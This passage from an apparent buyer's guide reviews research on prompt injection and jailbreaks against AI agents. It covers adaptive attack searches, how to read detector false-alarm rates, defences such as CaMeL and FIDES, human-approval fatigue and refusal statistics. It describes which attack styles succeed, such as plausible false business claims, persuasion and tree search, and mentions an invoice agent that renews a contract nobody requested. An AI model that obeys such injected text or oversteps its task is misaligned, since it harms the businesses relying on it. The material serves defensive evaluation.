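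The team also deliberately allowed attackers many attempts, up to 800 per scenario in the automated search. Where the search succeeded, the median number of attempts before the first success was only 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. The feedback may have helped attackers more than the number of attempts allowed. The search had access to the agent's responses and to how suspicious the detector rated each attempt, while a supplier who emails an offer normally sees only the reply. But a determined supplier could buy the same product and practise on it in private.

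### Newer models and stronger attackers

Static attacks now almost never work against the best models, so buyers learn very little about those models from them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether stronger attackers could still succeed. They had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and copying each other's best attempts. The agents had up to 320 tries between them at each of 100 scenarios.

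Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the attackers in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66% over all 320. The figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash were 34% and 10%. Three models with openly available weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios. A business that chooses one of these three to save money or to run it on its own computers should assume that a capable attacker will get past the model.

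The result depended heavily on which model was attacking. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario over 150 tries when three older Gemini models attacked it. Its resistance rate fell to 87% only when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. A vendor's perfect score may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak, and a score from last year is little guide to how a system will resist attackers who have this year's models.

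Kurakin and colleagues also found that attackers did better when they could read the defending model's reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, Gemini 4 Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92% when its reasoning was visible. Products that show users an agent's reasoning may help attackers somewhat.

These figures probably overstate the danger in one respect. The attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. The team chose harmless actions so that a model had to recognise that an order came from the wrong source and couldn't rely on recognising harm. A model that would record the blood pressure might well refuse to email a company's contracts to a stranger. Google had also switched off its defences outside the model. In a separate test with those defences on, attackers broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios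 on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries. That test used a weaker attacker and different goals, so it can't show how much the outside defences contributed.

Better training probably explains part of the improvement since 2025. Nasr and colleagues noted that, in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks had failed, while training that kept generating new attacks against the current model had made models robust, at least to the kinds of attack it covered. OpenAI has since applied a similar idea to language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained an attacking model through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing, and used it to harden GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls the hardened model highly robust to injections. The attacker was trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, so a buyer whose assistant reads scanned offers should ask for separate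 results on images.

### Why recent success rates differ so much

Three studies from late 2026 tested injections in work closer to a business's own, and their headline rates range from 17% to 65%.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long computing tasks, such as fixing faulty programs and setting up servers. The researchers planted 56 kinds of attack in file names, documents, settings and other material that the agents would meet. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on turning industrial documents into structured records, for example by extracting prices and compliance data from suppliers' offers. Attacks succeeded in 65.1% of the 3,000 trials overall and in 62.8% of the procurement trials.

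Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, studied attacks that tamper with the user's task without replacing it. In one of their 90 cases, a customer asks for a refund on a damaged item. The sales platform's records authorise $899.99, but the customer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise the refund to $1,074.99. An agent that accepts the claim still resolves the dispute, as its user asked, but pays too much. The team counts a claim as an injection if it purports to settle something its source has no authority to decide. A supplier may state its own price, for example, but may not decide how the manufacturer scores late delivery.

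| Study | Models | Attacker's goal | What counts as success | Success rate without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 19, small and large | Steal data, alter files, gain access | An AI judge finds that the attack influenced the agent | 19.6% on average |
| Watson and colleagues | 5, of which 3 small and open | Change, omit or leak part of a record | Telltale text appears in the output | 65.1% |
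| Zhang and colleagues | 5, all large | Put a wrong value or message into the user's task | The specified harmful change appears | 17.0% on average |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of models. In Watson and colleagues' study, attacks on the three small open models succeeded between 84% and 90% of the time, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model. The average for the two commercial models is about 33%. The study also put the attack in the prompt itself, which a supplier can't normally edit, in half of the trials. Those attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for attacks hidden in the documents.

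The attacker's goal matters just as much. The Claude model never followed a plain order to override its instructions, but it accepted false information in 45% of trials, and GPT-4o accepted it every time. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a defence that detects and removes injected text. With this defence on, attacks that gave the agent a new objective succeeded 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.1% for false statements about the current situation. False statements are harder to detect because they look like ordinary business information.

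For the purchasing assistant, the more dangerous offer may therefore be one that tells a plausible lie, such as that the manufacturer has already agreed to a price increase. Limiting the agent to approved tools barely helps either, because an inflated refund uses the same tool as a correct one. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time against a defence of this kind. They chose tasks in which the agent had to make the decision that the attacker wanted to influence, so their 17% is not the chance that any given lie will work.

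The scoring method can also change the results. Besides the AI judge, Nguyen and colleagues used fixed checks for concrete damage, such as a stolen file or an altered password. The checks gave a lower average than the judge, 15.4%, but higher rates for some models. GPT-5.4's rate was 12.6% with the judge and 19.6% with the checks. People who reviewed a sample of runs found that the judge tended to miss successful attacks. The lowest rate in the study, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

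Watson and colleagues searched the output for telltale text, which is quick but can't show why the text is there. In one procurement trial, the Claude model ignored an instruction to change the quoted price to one cent and reported the attempt. In another, it warned about a suspicious confidential passage but repeated the secret reference number in the warning, which was still a real leak.

A successful attack may leave no sign in the finished work. Nguyen and colleagues judged GPT-5 compromised in 26.3% of attacked runs, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of them. It often treated the injected instruction as one more step in the task.

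The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple research harness and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the drop is probably due to chance, because an attack that works once may fail when repeated, even in the same harness.

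Nguyen and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues. On tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them, adding explicit instructions to resist injections cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Marking the untrusted text cut it to about 26%, and two general-purpose safety classifiers cut it to about 44%. The likely explanation is that these attacks were static, so nobody rewrote them to get round the new instructions. Attacks rewritten in that way defeated the prompt defences in 2025.

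Added instructions are therefore useful against an attacker who sends the same text to thousands of companies, but weak against one who studies a particular buyer. They can also help or hurt a model's ordinary work. With the instructions, the share of tasks completed under attack rose by 42 percentage points for one small Google model and fell by 17 points for another, so a vendor should test them on the model it uses.

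### How many of a detector's alarms are real

A detector that catches 99% of malicious documents and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones sounds excellent. Whether its alarms mean much depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is malicious and the manufacturer screens a million documents:

- 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 99 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector wrongly flags 9,999 of them.
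- Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1%.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If *p* is the share of documents that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Published tests usually hide the problem because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. If half of the documents were malicious, 99% of the alarms from the detector in the example would be real. One of the team's own detectors, which looks for hijacking in records of an agent's actions, raised about 12 false alarms for every real one when 2% of sessions were under attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026)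 tested two detectors that screen text and found that 89% and 81% of their alarms were real when one input in ten was an injection, but 7% and 4% were real when one in a thousand was.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after them. If the manufacturer receives 200 attachments a day and a person reviews each flagged one, a 1% false-alarm rate means about two reviews a day. That is manageable, although a reviewer who sees a hundred false alarms for each real one may stop looking carefully. If the system silently discards flagged offers, one honest supplier in a hundred loses the chance to compete. False alarms also add up within a task. At the same 1% rate, an agent that reads ten harmless documents has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors are independent. *PromptShield* (2025) considers even a 3% false-alarm rate too high for practical use.

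Many available detectors do much worse. Liu tested fifteen on harmless tool results from two agent benchmarks, and the share wrongly flagged ranged from zero to more than 90%. PIGuard flagged a routine message confirming a password change. At its normal setting, it would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo's user tasks with no attack under way. This helps explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro completed so few tasks with PIGuard in Nasr and colleagues' study.

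A high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. When Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless inputs caused false alarms, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in a benchmark called BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included more than a thousand inputs from BIPIA. A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on the two agent benchmarks, catching 82.2% of the injections in one and all of those in the other. Its training data resembled what agents read but overlapped with none of the benchmarks. All of the attacks were static, so these detection rates are probably the most a buyer could expect against an attacker who adapts.

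At its normal setting, the Horizon-Labs detector raised no false alarms on 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of almost 1% could produce the same result by luck. If one document in 10,000 is malicious, the false-alarm rate must be about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 30,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. Few vendors will have run such a test on documents like the buyer's, but a manufacturer with a large archive of past offers could run it on its own files.

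## Limits enforced outside the model

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and inserts the answer into a command written in SQL, the language most databases use. An attacker who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, for example to print every customer's record. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by using parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the command, so it treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if it looks like SQL.

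A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The harness joins the system prompt, the clerk's request and the supplier's offer into one stream of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed. Training, marking and detection are all attempts to add the missing separation.

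*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models made this distinction. Every model tested did poorly, and the usual remedies either barely helped or made the model less useful. Those models are old, and the best current ones resist far more attacks. But they still receive instructions and data in one stream, so their resistance depends on how often they correctly judge which is which.

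David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but with a language model they have to assume that someone will eventually confuse it, so they have to limit what the model can do once that happens. David C suggests that a language model may not suit a job if the business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

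### What the impossibility proofs assume

Some researchers have tried to prove that no cure exists. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, make three assumptions:

- Trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal computation.
- Nothing in the model's architecture permanently marks which text is which.
- Decisions such as whether to refuse a request or authorise a tool come out of that computation.

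They show that such a model can't always tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the source from the model's internal representations is

error = ½ (1 − *TV*),

where *TV* (total variation distance) is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns and 1 if the patterns never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error.

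One security requirement is that a model make the same decisions about refusals and tool use whenever two untrusted texts mean the same thing. An attacker can reword, translate or misspell a text in endless ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so it can't guarantee that the model will always meet this requirement.

Ordinary language models probably meet the first two assumptions, although developers don't always publish their designs. Whether the third holds depends on the harness. If separate software decides whether each tool request may go ahead, the model no longer authorises the action. Pant and colleagues explicitly exclude such systems from their result.

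The proof also supports less than its title suggests. It shows that finite training can't certify a model's behaviour on wordings it has never seen, but not that every model can be successfully attacked. In the paper's small trial, two models refused all five injected requests. The requirement also concerns wording, not meaning, so a model could satisfy it and still obey a clearly written instruction in a supplier's offer.

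*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model sees it, can at once leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every result safe. A safe prompt can be changed into an unsafe one in tiny steps, passing through a prompt exactly on the borderline. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave the borderline prompt unchanged, and that prompt doesn't count as safe.

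The proof is computer-checked, but few commercial defences meet its assumptions. It assumes that a defence never makes a sudden jump, which a detector does when it blocks a document. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude output filters, human review and changes to the model itself. Successful adaptive attacks give buyers much better evidence against detectors than this theorem does.

### The rule against combining three powers

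A simple way to limit the damage is to deny the agent one of the capabilities an attacker needs. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, someone can plant an instruction in the content it reads and have it collect the data and send it to the attacker.

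Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of these abilities within one session: to process untrustworthy inputs, to access private data or sensitive systems, and to communicate externally or change something. Meta's version is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes such as altering a supplier's bank details. An agent that needs all three abilities must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check.

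The purchasing assistant has all three properties, so the manufacturer would have to remove one:

| Property removed | What the assistant could still do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read offers from vetted suppliers only | A vetted supplier, or someone using its email account, plants an instruction |
| Private data | Read one offer at a time, without the archive or competing prices | An injection sends the supplier a misleading reply |
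| External action | Compare offers and draft emails for the clerk to send | An injection distorts the comparison |

Removing private data is difficult because the competing offers are also confidential, and the assistant needs them to make the comparison it was bought for.

Willison considers outward communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making a system much less useful. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began releasing widely in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. OpenAI warns that an injection could still make an answer less accurate.

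Such restrictions can let data leak even when the software enforces them as written. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, could connect only to approved internet domains, but these included Anthropic's own API. In January 2026, Willison reported that the security firm Prompt Armor had used this access to make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. A buyer therefore needs to ask whether a stranger could receive data through any approved destination, including the vendor's own services.

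### Limiting each task

Least privilege means giving a system only the data and powers its task needs. It is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software, because an agent can find unexpected ways to complete its task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to make a new contract.

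OpenAI recommends granting authority task by task and requiring separate approval for new commitments. It also advises placing each control close to the effect it limits. For example, a payment system should enforce its own spending threshold, so that it still holds if the agent malfunctions. An update can add powers to an existing tool. If an update lets an archive search tool edit contracts, that function should stay off until someone has reviewed it.

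David C repeats a useful rule of thumb from an online discussion involving Willison: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A supplier can't search the manufacturer's archive, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search it after reading that supplier's offer. The assistant could search first, but it would then hold private data while reading the offer, so it would need a limit on where that data could go.

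A sandbox that permits email can't provide that limit, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

To distinguish a legitimate email from a leak, the software around the model has to know where the contents came from. CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks this and also keeps outsiders' text away from the model that plans the work. It divides the assistant's work as follows:

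1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and writes a short program, for example to read three offers, extract their prices and email the comparison to the purchasing team. This model never sees what the tools return, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an offer, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the fact. It makes no decisions about what to do next.
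4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security rules and blocks any call that breaks them.

A malicious offer can supply a false price, but it can't add a step to the program. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a deterministic guarantee, meaning it comes from fixed rules rather than a model's judgement about whether text looks suspicious.

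The design suits tasks whose steps someone can plan in advance. It is much less suited to a request such as "read this supplier's email and do what it asks", because the untrusted text has to determine the action.

### FIDES follows the data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planning model see some results as it works. It attaches two labels to each piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data.

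When the system combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted. Only people who may read every part may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

For example, when two suppliers submit offers, each supplier may read only its own. Purchasing staff may read both offers, and only they may read a comparison of the two.

Suppose that the clerk asks the assistant to compare offers from suppliers A, B and C, email the comparison to the purchasing team, and ask the cheapest supplier whether it can deliver by March. C's offer contains a hidden instruction to email the competing prices to an outside address. With suitable rules, FIDES would handle the task like this:

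1. The main model starts with the clerk's request, which the system trusts.
2. The model requests the offers. The harness labels their contents untrusted and stores them in variables, so the model sees only placeholders.
3. The main model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to compare the stored offers. That model reads the hidden instruction but can't send an email. The harness stores its comparison as untrusted text that only purchasing staff may read.
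4. The main model requests an email to the purchasing team with the stored comparison. The harness allows it, because the decision to send and the address came from trusted information and every recipient may read the contents.
5. The main model asks which supplier is cheapest, and the harness restricts the quarantined model's answer to A, B or C. The rules can let such a short answer guide the next step, because one letter can't carry an instruction. The main model then sends the delivery question to the address in the company's own supplier register.

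So far the harness hasn't had to block anything, because the model that requests emails never saw the hidden instruction. But if the main model opens C's full offer to check an ambiguous delivery term, everything it does from then on counts as untrusted. If it then follows the hidden instruction and requests an email containing A's and B's prices, the harness blocks the email because untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it and because the outside recipient has no right to read those prices. The harness doesn't need to recognise the instruction as malicious to block the email.

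The harness would now also block an innocent email asking C about March. The clerk could send that one by hand.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If the labels and rules are correct, FIDES guarantees that untrusted text can't trigger the actions the rules protect, except through any short answers the rules allow. It also guarantees that the assistant won't directly pass data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Both guarantees hold however the attacker words the instruction.

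These limits don't guarantee that the comparison is accurate. The hidden instruction could cause the quarantined model to rank C first or, in an example from Costa and colleagues, to return an empty summary. The harness would still let the assistant email the false comparison to the purchasing team, because that email is permitted. It would also accept "C" as the cheapest supplier, even if C were the most expensive. A stricter rule could require every email to contain only trusted content, but then the assistant couldn't email a summary of any outsider's document.

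Information can also leak indirectly. If the assistant asks only the cheapest supplier about delivery, that supplier learns that its price was the lowest. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to do so would block most useful work. CaMeL has the same weakness. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. In one, an attacker triggers an error that reveals information.

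This protection depends on correct labels. If the clerk copies text from C's offer into the request, the system treats it as the clerk's own words. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. A vendor that adds a tool and forgets to label its results could therefore reintroduce the vulnerability without anyone noticing.

### The cost in completed tasks

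Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. FIDES cut this to 21 with its security rules off and to zero with them on. An ordinary agent that checked labels before each action also stopped every injection but completed fewer tasks.

The zero needs some qualification because the labels suited the test perfectly. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a real vendor has to label data without knowing where the attacks will come from. AgentDojo also counted three successful attacks on FIDES, but the team discounted them after checking them by hand. Across all the systems, the team discounted attempts that the rules had blocked, messages that the rules allowed and attacks that only changed text. The last group includes the kind of false comparison that could cost a manufacturer money.

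The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average task completion rate across the four settings fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Some of these failures were by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables or opened untrusted data unnecessarily. OpenAI's o1, a more capable model, raised FIDES's completion rate in the travel setting from 41% to 68%, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

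CaMeL had a smaller reported drop in task completion than FIDES. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and no injection within its stated scope succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which would make each task more expensive. The two systems were tested with different models, so these figures don't show that CaMeL is better than FIDES.

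Buyers need to measure how much these limits reduce an assistant's usefulness on their own tasks. An assistant that mostly extracts prices into a table might lose very little, while one that acts on customers' written requests could become nearly useless.

### An adaptive test with a weak attacker

All of these security results come from tests with static attacks. Prompts and filters also looked strong in such tests before adaptive attacks broke them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and what it may do with them. A language model writes these rules for each task and can loosen them during the task.

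The researchers targeted that model with an injection that described the malicious action as harmless, necessary and already authorised. They hoped the model would then add it to the permitted actions. They ran the test three times on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and office tasks, using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the rules.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
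|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. The researchers think its gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

This is weak evidence that such systems withstand adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack by hand, whereas Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to revise each attack hundreds of times. The small agent ignored every injection in the office tasks even without a defence, so only the banking and Slack results provide evidence about Progent. Narisetty's team did not attack CaMeL or FIDES. Its members work at LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, but they state these limits plainly.

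Fixed checks will probably still hold up better than detectors. An attacker can get past a detector by finding wording that looks innocent, but getting past a fixed check requires finding a mistake in the rules or reaching the goal through permitted actions. Narisetty and colleagues leave attacks through permitted actions for future work. These attacks should worry the manufacturer most, because a supplier who wants a favourable ranking doesn't need the assistant to do anything forbidden.

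### How carefully people check

When a task needs an action that the rules can't safely allow, the usual solution is to have a person approve it. Meta's rule relies on human approval, and CaMeL asks the user to approve some actions that depend on untrusted data. Approval works only if the person notices when something is wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session with the coding agent, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Even early in a session, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and fatigue lowered that to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

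Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a safeguard classifier to decide whether the agent may proceed. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Anthropic had a stake in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also in a study, and an employee protecting a company's real database might look more carefully. A strange email address may be easier for a purchasing clerk to spot than a dangerous command is for a programmer. Even so, the gap is so large that a vendor shouldn't count routine approval clicks as a strong protection.

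The classifier isn't a fixed limit either. Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. OpenAI similarly advises never relying on a model's review alone to stop an action that must not happen automatically.

Approval probably works better when requests are rare and easy to judge. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the data or system involved and the destination. The purchasing assistant could send routine delivery questions to registered suppliers without approval, as long as the harness fixed the wording and the addresses. Before emailing a new address, it would stop and show the clerk the full message, the recipient and the source documents, because the clerk couldn't judge a bare "Allow email?"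 request.

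## Safeguards against users who seek harmful help

Limits on tools help much less against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, because the answer itself may be harmful. An employee who gets the purchasing assistant to write a forged safety certificate or working malware can copy the text. Developers therefore have to check both users' requests and the model's answers, and they use several layers of checks because each one makes mistakes.

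### Two requests

Suppose the manufacturer's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1. A disgruntled employee asks it for ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. A security engineer asks it to review the source code of the company's supplier website and fix any flaws.

Refusal training is the innermost layer, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests and help with legitimate ones. The model will probably refuse the employee and start work for the engineer, but the employee can then try again with a more convincing story.

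Classifiers work separately from the model, so they can block a user who has persuaded the model to help. Anthropic screens for hacking in two stages. A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and flags any traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversation, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. Both requests would reach the second stage because both concern security.

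Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers should do when Fable 5 returned to service:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding malware from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block the rest as a safety margin |
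| Benign | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Fable 5.1 also lets any customer search source code for flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers because they often lack the source code. It should therefore allow the engineer's review and block the ransomware request.

In Anthropic's own apps, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1. A user blocked by mistake still gets an answer, while an attacker doesn't get the newer model's skills. Opus 4.8 may also refuse a harmful request. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, the classifiers flagged requests so consistently that the company considers Fable 5.1 no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8.

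Account monitoring looks for patterns that a single request doesn't reveal, such as an employee asking for ransomware one component at a time. It can also change how the model responds to an account. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk.

Now suppose the engineer finds a flaw and, to convince managers that it is serious, asks for a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. This is routine in penetration testing, but an attacker might send exactly the same words, so the classifiers should block it. The manufacturer can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted organisations looser safeguards. OpenAI offers defenders similar access through Daybreak Blue. Vetting establishes who is asking and on whose authority, which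 a classifier can't determine from the text.

### What refusal training stops by itself

In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) with its production safeguards off. One test used 61 malicious coding requests, such as creating malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Each request ran ten times in Claude Code with its usual system prompt. In a separate test, the model controlled a sandboxed computer and received 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content or large-scale abuse.

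| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |

The model alone failed to refuse about one in ten malicious coding requests and one in seven malicious computer tasks. Opus 5 was the best of the four at refusing computer tasks but the worst at refusing coding requests, so a vendor's refusal rate for chat or coding is weak evidence of how often an agent that operates a screen will refuse malicious tasks.

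The system prompt greatly affects how often a model gives harmful answers. Anthropic sent single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful answer 5.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Fable 5. With claude.ai's system prompt, the rate for Fable 5.1 fell to 0.5%. In many of the failures, the model refused the explicit request but then supplied related practical detail. Anthropic grades these cases strictly, and many of the answers discouraged the harmful act. It encourages companies that use the API to add their own safety instructions, so buyers should ask whether their vendor has.

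OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacking models wrote the fixed set of jailbreaks to beat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise them all.

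### An automated study of 7,826 harmful requests

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested how well Claude models resist an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request. The first version, from June 2026, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. The figures below come from a later revision, which added Fable 5.1 and used a new panel of judges to check the results for all three models.

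The study starts from 7,826 "harmful intents", each a short statement of something a model shouldn't help with, in ten categories that include privacy, crime and child safety. An open-weight model with its refusals removed turned them into attacks of four families:

- Tree search tries several versions of a prompt, keeps the most promising and branches out from them, for up to three rounds.
- Iterative rewriting revises the prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel runs.
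- Persuasion recasts the request once, without seeing how the target responds.
- Static disguise applies a fixed change, such as encoding the request or splitting it up.

Automated judges often count an answer as harmful because it sounds cooperative, even if it contains nothing dangerous. Franco therefore used one model to pick out attacks that seemed to have worked, then sent each answer to five judge models from different developers. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of them found the answer genuinely harmful.

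| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative rewriting (part of the intents only) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguise | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Static disguises for harmful requests almost never worked, just as fixed injections now fail against the best models. The adaptive attacks that succeeded usually took only one or two rounds, so blocking users after a dozen refusals would not stop most of them.

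Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, especially against persuasion. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 also gave harmful answers more often in Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, and Anthropic's reviewers thought it was somewhat more easily swayed by framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. Buyers therefore shouldn't assume that an updated model is as robust as the version they tested.

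The percentages depend heavily on how many of the five judges must agree. For tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8's rate was 10.4% if one judge's vote was enough, 5.8% under the four-vote rule and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three under every rule. Nobody has checked the judgements by hand on a large scale. In a small sample, about a fifth of the confirmed answers opened with a refusal or a warning but then gave the harmful content. A vendor that counts refusals by their first sentence will therefore overstate its system's safety.

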